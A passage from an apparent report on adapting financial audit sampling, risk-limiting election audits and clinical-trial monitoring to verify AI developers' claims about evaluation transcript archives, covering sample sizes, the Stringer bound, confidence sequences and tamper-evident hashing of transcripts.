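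Projection matters just as much with transcripts. Three discrepancies in a sample of 5,990 project to about 1,000 in the archive. If the developer corrects only those three scores, nearly all the errors remain and the summary claim is as doubtful as before.

### The audit risk model

Jones's sample of 110 is typical of auditing, and it looks tiny beside 5,990. One reason is that his tolerable misstatement was about 3.5% of the money he sampled from. The other is that an audit sample is only one of several sources of evidence. The PCAOB expresses the relationship in a formula:

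AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is audit risk, the chance that the accounts contain a misstatement as large as the tolerable amount and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that such a misstatement arises, and control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop or catch it. AP and TD together make up detection risk, the chance that the auditor's work fails to find it. AP covers analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's sales with last year's, and other relevant tests. TD covers the test of details, which is usually done on a sample.

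An auditor who wants an audit risk of 5% can solve for the risk that the sample may carry:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

The table applies this to the example archive, with inherent risk at 100%.

| Control risk | Risk that other tests miss the error | Risk the sample may carry | Transcripts to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 5,990 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 4,605 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 3,219 |
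| 50% | 30% | 33% | 2,197 |

The savings depend on estimates of both risks. If an inspector estimated each at 50% and both were really 100%, the audit risk would be 20% instead of 5%. The PCAOB describes the model as a planning aid that leaves out some factors.

The terms are also conditional, so AP is the chance that the auditor's other tests miss an error that the company's controls have already missed. If a developer grades its transcripts with a language model and the inspector checks them with a similar one, the second model may well miss the same errors as the first. The right value for AP could then be close to 100%, even if the inspector's model does well on ordinary transcripts.

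Under IAASA's standard, auditors can't lower their estimate of risk based on a company's controls unless they have tested those controls. These tests can use small samples. In the PCAOB's example, a sample of 60 items with no lapses is enough to conclude that the control fails less than 5% of the time. (This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 0.05 is 60.) Two or more lapses would be too many. Auditors can tolerate rates as high as 5% or 10% because a skipped check does not always cause an error. An inspector could use 60 records to test whether a developer's staff gave flagged scores the second review that its procedures call for, but would still have to read transcripts to find out whether the reviewers were right.

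### Unreadable records and one-off errors

Paragraph 11 of ISA 530 covers sampled items that the auditor can't examine, such as when the company has lost the paperwork. The auditor must count such an item as a misstatement unless a suitable alternative check is available. If a customer doesn't answer a letter, for example, the auditor might look for a later payment from that customer.

Suppose a developer has redacted one of the 5,990 sampled transcripts for security reasons and the other 5,989 are correct. Under paragraph 11, the redacted transcript counts as a discrepancy. The 95% upper limit on the discrepancy rate rises from 0.05% to 0.079%, or about 1,580 hidden failures, and the inspector can no longer accept the claim. The inspector could solve this problem with a copy of the transcript from a cloud provider's logs, but not by rerunning the test, because the model may behave differently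 the second time.

AS 2315 is a little more lenient for tests of amounts. The auditor may leave an item unexamined if counting it as misstated would not change the conclusion. Otherwise, the auditor should consider other ways of getting the evidence. In either case, the auditor should consider whether the reason the item could not be examined casts doubt on management's honesty. For an inspector who allows no discrepancies, the two standards have much the same result, because counting even one unreadable transcript as a discrepancy changes the conclusion. The larger plan of about 9,490 transcripts could count that transcript as the one discrepancy it allows.

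The rule is harsh on careless but honest developers. If 0.1% of an archive were unreadable for innocent reasons, a sample of 5,990 would contain about six such transcripts and the claim would fail. But without the rule, a developer could protect any claim by losing the worst records. The inspector should ask about redactions and damaged files before drawing the sample, so that there is time to arrange access or alternative evidence.

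IAASA allows an auditor to replace a sampled item only when the planned check doesn't apply to it, as with a properly cancelled cheque. A run that crashed before the model received its task might qualify, if the developer never counted it in the summary.

Paragraph 13 allows an auditor to treat an error as a one-off anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must do extra work to be highly certain that the error does not affect the rest of the population. The auditor can then leave the anomaly out of the projection but must still count its own amount.

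Developers will often have a plausible explanation for a wrong score, such as the grader timing out during a network failure. To accept that as an anomaly, an inspector would have to establish when the failure began and ended, examine the other transcripts graded during it, and obtain evidence that nothing similar happened at other times. When errors share a feature, IAASA suggests the more useful step of testing every item in the population that has it. If the network failure affected 4,000 transcripts, regrading all of them would show how much it distorted the scores. The inspector would still need a sample of the rest of the archive to show no unexplained discrepancies.

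### Monetary unit sampling

Jones dealt with large balances by putting them in separate groups. Monetary unit sampling accounts for size automatically by sampling individual dollars from the total balance. The AICPA compares each selected dollar to a hook that snags the whole invoice containing it, so a $40,000 invoice is a hundred times as likely to be selected as a $400 one.

An auditor might test a balance of $10 million with a tolerable misstatement of $300,000 and a 5% risk of incorrect acceptance. The auditor divides $300,000 by 3, the factor from the rule of three, which gives an interval of $100,000 and therefore 100 selections. A random number between 1 and 100,000 sets the starting point. If it is 37,000, the auditor adds up the invoices in order and picks those containing the 37,000th dollar, the 137,000th, the 237,000th and so on.

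| Invoice | Amount | Running total | Selected dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $22,000 | $22,000 | none |
| B | $60,000 | $82,000 | 37,000th |
| C | $15,000 | $97,000 | none |
| D | $130,000 | $227,000 | 137,000th |
| E | $8,000 | $235,000 | none |
| F | $40,000 | $275,000 | 237,000th |

Invoice D is larger than the interval, so any starting point would have selected it. Invoice B had a 60% chance and invoice E an 8% chance.

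Suppose 99 of the selections are correct, but invoice F should have been $30,000. It is overstated by 25%, a proportion auditors call the tainting. Invoice F represents a full interval of $100,000, so the auditor projects an error of 25% of that, or $25,000.

The auditor also needs an upper limit. With no errors in the sample, the limit would have been 3.00 × $100,000, or exactly the tolerable $300,000. With one invoice that was entirely false, AICPA's factor rises to 4.75, and the limit would be $475,000. Invoice F is only 25% wrong, so the auditor adds 25% of the difference between the two limits, which is $43,750. The result is $343,750, or about $343,000 with less rounded factors. In general,

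upper limit = interval × (3.00 + 1.75*t*₁ + 1.55*t*₂ + 1.46*t*₃ + …)

where *t*₁ is the largest tainting, *t*₂ the next largest, and so on. (Errors in invoices larger than the interval go in at their actual amount, since the auditor examines all of those.) This is the Stringer bound, named after Kenneth Stringer, an accountant who devised it in the early 1960s.

The limit is above $300,000, so the auditor cannot accept the balance, even though the best estimate of the error is only $25,000. The plan allowed for no error, like a manufacturing plan with an acceptance number of zero. An auditor who expects some error can allow for it in advance. Under the AICPA's method, allowing for $25,000 of error shortens the interval to about $86,700 and raises the sample size to 116. The same 25% error would then give a limit of about $298,000, and the auditor could accept the balance.

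The auditor can also extend the sample afterwards. The AICPA describes halving the interval, which adds another 100 selections. If all of those were correct, the limit would fall to about $172,000. This second chance to pass slightly increases the risk of incorrect acceptance. For a balance in which 3% of the dollars are entirely false, extending the sample after a single error would raise that risk from 4.8% to about 5.5%.

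The Stringer bound is conservative, because the 3.00 in the formula treats any undetected errors as 100% of the recorded amount. The AICPA acknowledges that the method can overstate the allowance for sampling risk and so lead auditors to reject acceptable balances. The method also works best for detecting overstatements, because an invoice recorded at far less than its true amount has a small chance of selection, and one recorded at zero has none.

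### From dollars to weights

That last weakness would make the method fail if an inspector applied it to transcripts unchanged. An invoice's recorded amount limits how far it can be overstated, but a transcript's recorded score doesn't. Every hidden failure in the example archive is recorded as a "pass" and adds nothing to the failure count, so a sample drawn in proportion to recorded failures would never include one.

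A better weight is how much the summary claim would change if the transcript's score were wrong. The inspector can calculate this from the claim's definition for every transcript before reading any. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (Norris, 2018) describes a similar situation in audits of California's public health insurance. Auditors know the amount of every payment claim, in populations of up to 1.7 million, but learn the errors only in the claims they sample. They project those errors to the whole population, and the clinic or pharmacy must repay the projected amount or a related one.

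Weights help most when test suites differ in size. Suppose a developer reports the plain average of the failure rates in two suites, one with 100,000 runs and the other with 1,000. A wrong score in the small suite moves the average 100 times as far as one in the large suite. If the small suite contains 20 hidden failures, the reported average is too low by a full percentage point. A simple random sample of 300 transcripts from both suites would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. If the sample weighted each transcript by its effect on the average, about half of the draws would come from the small suite, and the chance would be 95%.

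The same applies to severe harms. Suppose one of the 40 suites in the example archive tests for help with weapons, and the developer publishes a harm score in which a failure there counts 39 times as much as a failure elsewhere. A simple random sample of 5,990 would include about 150 transcripts from that suite. If they were all correct, the inspector could conclude only that the suite's discrepancy rate was below about 2%. A weighted sample of the same size would include about 2,995 transcripts from the suite and lower that limit to 0.1%.

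Tainting also applies to evaluation scores. If a grader gave an answer four points out of four for safety and the correct mark was three, the tainting is 25%. Norris notes that much of the theory of audit samples assumes errors are all or nothing. That assumption fits pass-or-fail scores but not scores on a scale, where treating every small disagreement as a complete error would make a developer's records look far worse than they are.

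The developer's claim about the example archive concerns a plain failure rate over all the runs, so each transcript has equal weight and weighted sampling is the same as simple random sampling.

In other cases there may be no natural weight. Accountants can use dollars as a common unit, but there is no such unit for comparing insults with a usable recipe for a nerve agent. The factor of 39 in the example came from the developer, and a developer could choose factors that steer readers away from its weakest suite. If the claim does not define the weights, an inspector would do better to sample and report on each kind of harm separately, even though this requires more reading. Weighting is also unsuitable for checking a claim that something never happened, because a single hidden case makes the claim false.

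### How audit firms choose their samples

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports the sampling policies of six large international firms, as described by the firms' sampling experts. For tests of controls, the stated inputs implied samples of 22 to 59 items. For tests of amounts, most samples had between 10 and 100 items, and monetary unit sampling was the dominant statistical method.

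The firms used different inputs in the calculation. Some usually planned for no misstatement, while one planned for 20% of the tolerable amount, which under AICPA's approximation makes a sample about 47% larger at a 5% risk. Confidence levels ranged from 30% to 96%. One firm used 30% when it considered the other risks low and its analytical procedures effective, and 95% when the opposite was true. At 30% confidence, the example archive would need a sample of only 714 transcripts, but other evidence is supposed to supply most of the assurance. Someone told only that "auditors would check about 700" might not realise this. The PCAOB cautions that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many related tests. The same caution applies to anyone borrowing sample sizes from auditors.

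All six firms permitted haphazard selection in tests of amounts, and three did not require a larger sample to make up for it. Christensen and colleagues point out that drawing a random sample is easy with ordinary spreadsheet software.

Evaluating samples caused more trouble than selecting them. Every firm generally required its staff to project errors, but one expert said that teams sometimes didn't because the error in the sample was small. An AICPA example shows how misleading a small sample error can be. In a balance of $500,000 with a tolerable misstatement of $15,000, an auditor finds six errors totaling $1,426. They project to $13,000, with an upper limit of $35,253. Another expert said that "most auditors cannot manually recalculate the projection". Christensen and colleagues add that earlier research and PCAOB inspection reports from 2008 had found similar difficulties.

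Firms also treated anomalies more generously than the words "extremely rare" suggest. One firm prohibited setting errors aside as anomalies, but another said it did so in less than half of its samples of this kind, and it required no consultation outside the audit team. The survey is more than ten years old and covers only what head offices said about policy, so it can't show how often teams made these mistakes. It still suggests that an inspector of AI evaluations should have software calculate the projection and the upper limit, and should not let the person who found an error decide alone that it doesn't count.

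### Software that checks every record

Auditors can now run software over every entry in a ledger, much as an inspector can run a scanner over every transcript. IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023), guidance from the board that writes the international auditing standards, explains that the auditor then investigates the entries the software flags, and may sample them if there are many and they are sufficiently alike. Under the same guidance, the entries it doesn't flag still need evidence from some other test, and the auditor must keep a margin for undetected errors even after covering the whole population.

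The IAASB lists bad reasons for adjusting the software when it flags too many items, including cutting the workload, matching last year's number of flags, and compensating for data known to be poor. An inspector under time pressure could adjust a scanner's threshold for the same reasons.

Suppose a scanner flags 20,000 of the two million transcripts, and readers find that all 20,000 have correct scores. The other 1,980,000 could still contain 1,000 hidden failures. To rule that out, an inspector who knew nothing about the scanner's reliability would need a clean sample of about 5,930 of the remaining transcripts, almost as many as without the scanner. Knowing the scanner's average accuracy would not be enough to rule it out either. If the scanner caught just 1% of hidden failures at random, it would flag about ten of the 1,000, and the readers would almost certainly have seen at least one.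 The main danger, as with human readers, is a kind of failure that the scanner never recognises. In the audit risk model, AP is then roughly the chance that the archive's hidden failures are of such a kind, which cannot be calculated from the scanner's own output.

US rules have begun to address such software. The PCAOB amended two of its evidence standards for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so the first full audits under them cover 2026. It reasoned that badly designed analysis may not give auditors enough evidence for an opinion (Federal Register, 2024). According to the approval order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, the amendments set out what auditors must do about items that need further investigation and when one procedure serves several purposes. Running a program over all the data therefore doesn't by itself complete the audit.

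Another change concerns electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes on to its auditor. PCAOB (2025) requires the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, and to carry out tests. An AI developer's archive may likewise include results from outside testing firms. An inspector who gets these results through the developer should find out how the developer handled them, or ask the testing firm for its own copy.

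The international standards are changing too, though ISA 530 is not being revised. In August 2026, IAASB (2026) published drafts of new standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, with comments due by December 15. The IAASB aims to issue final versions in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The drafts would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, which they now only have to consider, by looking at attributes such as completeness, authenticity and absence of bias.

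The drafts would also let auditors do without samples more often. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard setter, auditors must currently test the figures themselves for every material balance, whatever the assessed risk. The drafts would let them rely on tests of the company's controls alone, provided the inherent risk is not at the higher end of the range and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. It would be hard to argue that a claim about how often an AI model helps with weapons or sabotages code meets the inherent risk condition, so an inspector following the auditors' example would still need to read transcripts under the new rules.

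## Risk-limiting election audits

Election officials regularly check claims about millions of records that a machine has scored. Colorado's voters cast nearly 2.74 million ballots in November 2026, according to Brown's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026), slightly more than the number of records in the example archive. To avoid recounting them all by hand, Colorado runs a risk-limiting audit, in which people read randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot.

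Older audit laws were cruder. California, for example, has required its counties to recount 1% of precincts by hand since 1965. Stark (2008) pointed out in *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits* that no fixed percentage short of 100% is enough for every contest, because fewer errors can overturn a close result. Other statisticians had worked out how large a sample must be to be likely to contain at least one error if there are enough errors to change the winner. (The figure of 5,990 transcripts comes from the same kind of calculation.) But hand counts routinely find small miscounts, and those methods included no rule for what to do after finding one.

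Stark's method assumes that the reported outcome is wrong until a sample of ballots provides strong evidence that it is right. If the first sample isn't convincing, officials draw more ballots, continuing to a full hand count if necessary. Only a full hand count can overturn a result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) caps it at 5% for statewide contests and 10% for countywide ones in audits that compare paper with machine records.

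A full count of the example archive would take one reader about 170 years, so an inspector needs another way to end the audit. The simplest is to stop reading and report that the claim is unconfirmed. Stopping this way can't increase the risk of confirming a false claim, just as election officials can switch from sampling to a full count at any time without increasing the risk of confirming a wrong result. The inspector's report would have to explain that "unconfirmed" doesn't mean "false".

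### Colorado's procedure

Each county keeps a ballot manifest, which lists every batch of ballots, the number of ballot cards in it, the scanner that read it and the container where it is stored. (A long ballot can have more than one card.) The county has to keep this list independently of the voting system, because otherwise a fault in that system could make ballots disappear from both the count and the manifest.

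On the tenth day after the election, the county finishes its count and exports the cast vote records, which contain the machine's reading of each card. It checks that there are as many records as cards in the manifest and that the records add up to the reported totals. Then it computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and uploads the files and hashes to the state so that any later change to the records can be detected.

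The state chooses the sample only after this. On the thirteenth day, it holds a public meeting to generate a random seed, a number that determines which ballots the software selects. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes officials rolling 20 ten-sided dice and publishing the result, 54023377576816319259. The selection software is open source, so anyone can enter the seed and the manifests and get the same list of ballots.

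At least two audit board members from different parties then fetch each selected ballot, or watch staff fetch it, and check the seals on its container. The board reports what it sees on the paper, and the state compares that with the machine's record. Transcript readers could likewise write down their own score before seeing the developer's, so that the developer's score doesn't influence them. If the results don't satisfy the risk limit, the state draws more ballots.

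Colorado finished its latest audit on November 19, 2026. According to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026), the state has found no discrepancy caused by malfunctioning voting equipment since these audits began in 2017. This claim does not cover discrepancies with other causes, such as a board member misreading a ballot.

Texas held its first statewide risk-limiting audit the same month. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports two objections to it. The activist Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and wanted a hand count of the whole race. The former television correspondent Lara Logan also wanted every ballot checked, along with the voters' eligibility. The complaint about sample size is weak, because a random sample of a few hundred ballots is strong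 evidence about a 12-point margin however many people voted. The point about eligibility is better, since auditors who read ballots can check only whether officials counted them correctly. Similarly, an inspector can't learn whether the developer ran the right tests by checking scores.

### Polling and comparison

Officials can use the sampled ballots in two main ways. In a ballot-polling audit, they count the votes in the sample and ignore the machine's record of each ballot. Suppose the reported result is 52% to 48%. As in Wald's sequential test, officials can keep a running ratio of the sample's probability if the report is right to its probability if the contest was a tie. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the ratio by 1.04, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.96. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit can stop when the ratio reaches 20. If the report is right, that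 takes about 3,770 ballots on average.

In a ballot-comparison audit, officials check each sampled paper ballot against the machine's record of that ballot. The worst error is a vote for the loser that the machine recorded for the winner, which inflates the margin by two votes. The machine must therefore misread at least 2% of the ballots to create a false four-point lead. If 149 random ballots all match their records, officials can rule out that much error at the 5% level.

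| Reported margin | Ballot polling, average sample | Ballot comparison, if every ballot matches |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 420 | 49 |
| 4 points | 3,770 | 149 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 598 |

The table assumes two candidates, a large contest and a 5% risk limit. When the margin shrinks to a third of its size, a comparison audit needs about three times as many ballots and a polling audit about nine times as many. In practice, officials would plan a somewhat larger comparison sample so that a single error wouldn't force them to count every ballot.

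Workloads also depend on how many contests officials audit. Colorado bases its sample size on the closest contest it has chosen to audit. Georgia officials audited 20 contests in November 2026 and hand-counted over a million ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

*Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes overstatements, which are errors that make the winner's margin look too large, from understatements, which make it look too small. Only overstatements cast doubt on the outcome. If a developer claims that a failure rate is below some limit, a failure scored as a pass is an overstatement and a pass scored as a failure is an understatement.

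Comparison requires a machine record that officials can match to a particular piece of paper. In 2018, counties with about 1.8% of Colorado's active voters lacked such records. Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018), in *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*, considered treating every ballot drawn from those counties as a two-vote error. That is simple, but it would use up about 3.6 points of the margin, so officials could never confirm a closer statewide result by sampling. Ottoboni and colleagues instead combined polling in those counties with comparison everywhere else. Their audit stops only when the two samples together rule out every way of dividing an outcome-changing error between the two groups of counties. An inspector could do something similar if a developer had kept individual scores for 39 suites but only a total for the fortieth. Colorado no longer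 needs the combination. According to the election group Verified Voting, every county in the audit now uses comparison, and the one county that counts by hand is exempt.

### Polling and comparison in the example archive

The developer of the example archive claims a failure rate of at most 0.1% and has recorded a rate of 0.05%. Suppose the recorded scores are all correct, but the inspector ignores them and reads transcripts afresh. The inspector could reasonably read 12,000 transcripts and confirm the claim if no more than six are failures. If the true rate were 0.1%, the sample would contain 12 failures on average, and the claim would pass only 4.6% of the time. But at the actual rate of 0.05%, it would contain six on average, and an honest developer would still fail the inspection about 40% of the time. To raise the chance of passing to 95%, the inspector would have to read about 31,400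 transcripts and allow 22 failures.

If the inspector checks the recorded scores instead, 5,990 transcripts are enough, and an archive with no discrepancies will always pass if the readers make no mistakes. The sample can be smaller because a computer has already counted the 1,000 recorded failures. Under polling, the number of those failures in the sample varies by chance, which makes the result less precise.

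Comparison doesn't require the inspector to trust the grader. If the grader's scores are inaccurate, the sample will probably contain discrepancies, which make the claim harder to confirm. The risk of confirming a false claim stays at 5% however inaccurate the scores are.

### Why repeated looks are a problem

An inspector who finds one discrepancy in 5,990 transcripts will want to read more. At a 5% risk, a fixed plan can allow one discrepancy in about 9,490 transcripts, two in 12,590, or three in 15,510. Each plan is sound if the inspector chooses it in advance. But if the inspector tries them in turn on a single growing sample and stops at the first one that passes, the chance of confirming a claim that is only just false is almost 11%, more than double the intended risk.

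Each extra look is another opportunity for a good result to appear by chance, and an inspector who stops there never sees whether the evidence would have worsened again. Ottoboni and colleagues warn that an audit which grows in steps can have a risk far above its stated limit unless it uses sequential tests or corrects for the number of looks. In the extreme case, a researcher who runs an ordinary significance test after every observation, and can collect data forever, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

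An ordinary 95% confidence interval has the same weakness. It promises that, for any one sample size chosen in advance, the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a stronger promise. In the notation of Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, where μ is the true value and *N* is the number of records, the two promises are:

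- ordinary interval: for every *n* up to *N*, P(μ is in interval *n*) ≥ 95%
- confidence sequence: P(μ is in interval *n* for every *n* up to *N*) ≥ 95%

With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the intervals is wrong. The inspector can therefore check the interval after every transcript and stop for any reason, such as running out of budget, and the latest interval still holds at 95% confidence.

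### How a confidence sequence works

The method can be understood as gambling with imaginary money. An inspector starts with $1 and bets that each transcript's score is correct, at odds that would be fair if exactly one score in 2,000 were wrong. For example, each bet could increase the inspector's money by 0.04% if the score is correct and reduce it by 80% if the score is wrong.

If the discrepancy rate is one in 2,000, these bets are fair and the inspector's average wealth stays at $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, because if more than 5% of inspectors reached $20 and stopped there, the average would be above $1. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in the 1930s. If the rate is higher, the bets are unfavorable and reaching $20 is even less likely. So an inspector who reaches $20 can confirm the claim with a 5% risk limit, no matter how often they checked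 their winnings along the way.

With these bets, it takes about 7,490 correct scores in a row to reach $20, and each discrepancy adds about 4,020 transcripts. An inspector who risked everything on each transcript would reach $20 after 5,990 correct scores, which is equivalent to the original plan with no discrepancies allowed. But the first discrepancy would leave the inspector with nothing, and sampling could never confirm the claim. The more cautious bets need 25% more transcripts if the archive has no discrepancies, but they let the inspector continue after finding one.

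The inspector can change the size of the bet as results come in, but must fix each bet before reading the transcript it applies to. A computer can produce a full confidence sequence by running the same game against every possible discrepancy rate at once. The interval at any moment contains all the rates against which the inspector has not yet reached $20.

The method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues works for both polling and comparison audits. For polling audits, they score a vote for the reported winner as 1, a vote for the loser as 0 and an invalid ballot as ½, so the reported winner won if the average is above ½. Comparison audits use a similar test of an average. Officials who want more assurance can keep reading ballots after confirming the result, and the risk limit still holds.

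### Risk-limiting financial audits

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, apply the same betting method to company accounts. Their auditor estimates what fraction of the recorded money is misstated, and stops once the confidence sequence is narrower than a chosen width. In an election audit, by contrast, officials test a reported result and don't need to estimate the exact margin.

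As in monetary unit sampling, the auditor is more likely to draw large transactions. But the auditor never draws the same transaction twice, and can change the selection probabilities after every draw. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method adjusts each result for how likely the transaction was to be selected. If the auditor makes a transaction twice as likely to be drawn as it would be based on its share of the money, any error in it counts half as much.

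The auditor may also have an AI system that predicts which entries are wrong. Shekhar and colleagues assume that nobody knows how accurate it will be on a new company's books, so the confidence level can't depend on its accuracy. They draw entries with large predicted errors more often, which works well when the predictions are good. They also use the predictions to cancel out some of the random variation in the estimate. For this, they use the audited entries to estimate how useful the predictions are, and give them no weight if they are useless. In the simulations, weighted sampling was noticeably better than drawing every entry with equal probability.

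A simpler calculation for the example archive suggests how large such savings could be. Suppose the archive contains 800 hidden failures, so the developer's claim is narrowly true. An inspector sampling at random would have to read roughly 130,000 transcripts for an even chance of confirming it. If a scanner flags 20,000 transcripts, including all 800 hidden failures, the inspector can read those and then only has to rule out 201 or more hidden failures among the rest. That takes a random sample of just over 29,000 transcripts with no hidden failures in it, which brings the total to about 49,000. If the scanner had instead flagged 20,000 transcripts at random, they would have included only about eight of the hidden failures, and reading them would have been mostly wasted effort.

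### Adaptive audits of AI systems

People who test AI systems often choose each test based on the last result and stop when they feel they have seen enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use betting to work out what such testing can establish. Their auditor looks for a failure mode, meaning a sizeable group of inputs (at least 5% of all inputs in their experiments) on which the system's average score is below some threshold. At each step the auditor chooses a group to bet against, but the test case must be drawn at random from that group.

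The auditor tests two opposing hypotheses. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it shows the system has one. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set budget of tests, and rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null before the budget runs out, so an auditor can fail a system early but must use the whole budget before passing it.

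Zhou and colleagues first tried this on science questions, simulating a model that did badly in chemistry. An auditor who already knew about the weakness could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 questions. Strategies that adapted to earlier answers did much better than strategies fixed in advance, and the fixed strategies often passed the faulty model. Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake such a pass for proof that the model is robust, when the audit was too weak to find the problem.

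The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the threshold at 83%, the adaptive auditor gradually shifted its sampling toward the weak categories. The best version of the test needed fewer readings than any other method except one that was given the list of weak categories in advance.

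An inspector couldn't use this method to check the claim about the example archive, because deliberately seeking out hard cases doesn't give a reliable estimate of the average. The method might help the inspector find a suite with a broken grader, but each suite is only 2.5% of the archive, so the inspector would have to lower the minimum group size from 5%. The method is also best suited to large faults, because showing that a suite's scores are right less than 83% of the time takes far fewer transcripts than showing that they are right less than 99.9% of the time.

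### What transcripts would need

These methods work for transcripts only if the developer first commits to an archive that can't be changed unnoticed. Colorado protects its machine records with hashes and its paper ballots with seals, but a transcript is a digital file that the developer could edit after learning that the inspector had selected it. The developer should therefore hash every transcript together with its score and give the hashes to the inspector before the draw. This needn't reveal anything confidential, because nobody can reconstruct a long transcript from its hash. When the inspector later opens a selected transcript, a computer can check that the transcript and score still match the hash.

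The inspector also needs a manifest that lists every run and where its transcript is stored. As in Colorado, the list should come from a system other than the one that produced the scores, and its total should match the number of transcripts. Hashing the manifest lets the inspector detect later changes to it, but not runs that were missing from the start. Finding those runs requires independent evidence, such as a run log.

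Finally, the developer must not be able to predict or choose the seed. If the developer knew it in advance, it could work out which 5,990 transcripts the inspector would read and correct wrong scores only in those. If it could choose the seed after finalizing the archive, and knew where the hidden failures were, it could try seeds until one gave a sample that missed them. Rolling dice in front of both sides after the developer has handed over the hashes prevents this and also stops the inspector from steering the selection.

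A risk-limiting audit also assumes that the paper ballots are a trustworthy record of what voters wanted. Ottoboni and colleagues say officials must check this separately, in a "compliance audit". The equivalent for transcripts is to check that each file accurately records what the model received, wrote and did. If the logging software dropped some of the model's actions before anyone computed the hashes, the readers could agree with every score and still confirm a false claim.

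## Risk-based monitoring of clinical trials

Election officials compare paper ballots with machine records for a small sample of votes, but drug companies long made a similar comparison for nearly every entry in their clinical trials. The company or institution that runs a trial, called the sponsor, seldom sees the patients. Doctors and nurses at each site, usually a hospital or clinic, write medical notes and copy the facts the sponsor needs into case report forms. In source data verification, a monitor working for the sponsor visits the site and checks the forms against the notes.

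According to *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), visits of this kind became standard in industry trials in the 1990s, after new international guidelines and some well-known fraud cases. The guidelines did not require sponsors to verify every entry, but many tried to. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) cites European regulators who suspected that sponsors had misunderstood the rules or were slow to give up old habits. Visits devoted mainly to verification can take up to a quarter of a trial's budget.

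### What verification corrected

Sheetz and colleagues analysed 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors and found that only 3.7% of entries changed after the site first typed them in. In the median trial, verification accounted for changes to 1.1% of entries, automatic queries from the data-entry software for 1.4%, and other reviews for 1.2%. These shares are estimates, because sites often corrected entries without recording the reason. They attributed a correction to verification if it followed a monitor's query, or if it came soon after a monitor's check and no other query explained it. Most of the team worked for drug companies, which would save money by verifying less.

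Changes to the data also don't reveal errors that monitors overlooked. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared a trial's results with and without full verification. According to Sheetz and colleagues, most of the errors that monitors found were random copying mistakes, which did not differ systematically between treatment groups and did not affect the main conclusions. But the monitors missed four patients who should not have been in the trial, even though they checked everything.

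Monitors may have been more useful for finding events that nobody had entered. In the median trial, sites added 7.5% of adverse events (medical problems that patients have during a trial) within a day of a monitor's check, and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Sites would have added some of these anyway, for example when late laboratory results arrived. Still, a sponsor can see from the database that a scheduled blood test is missing, but finding an unreported stroke may require someone to read the patient's notes.

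The case against verifying every trial entry does not apply to reading transcripts. A computer can catch copying errors in AI evaluations, but someone has to read the transcript to find a hidden failure, which is more like an unreported adverse event. Trials can also tolerate more random error, because mistakes that are equally common in both treatment groups rarely create a false difference between them. In an AI evaluation, such mistakes can make a claim about an absolute failure rate wrong. If 1.1% of the recorded passes in the example archive were wrong, the archive would contain about 22,000 hidden failures, 22 times the tolerable number.

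### From checking everything to checking by risk

In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised sponsors that verifying every entry might bring minimal benefit. It recommended checking the most important data for a sample of patients and visits. The basic idea of risk-based monitoring is that the sponsor works out which errors could harm patients or distort the results, and concentrates on those. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026), the 2013 guidance was still the operative US reference on monitoring in August 2026.

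The main international guideline is *E6 Good Clinical Practice*, published by ICH, a council of drug regulators and industry bodies. Its second revision, E6(R2), came out in November 2016 and advised sponsors to develop a systematic, prioritised, risk-based approach to monitoring, according to *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*.

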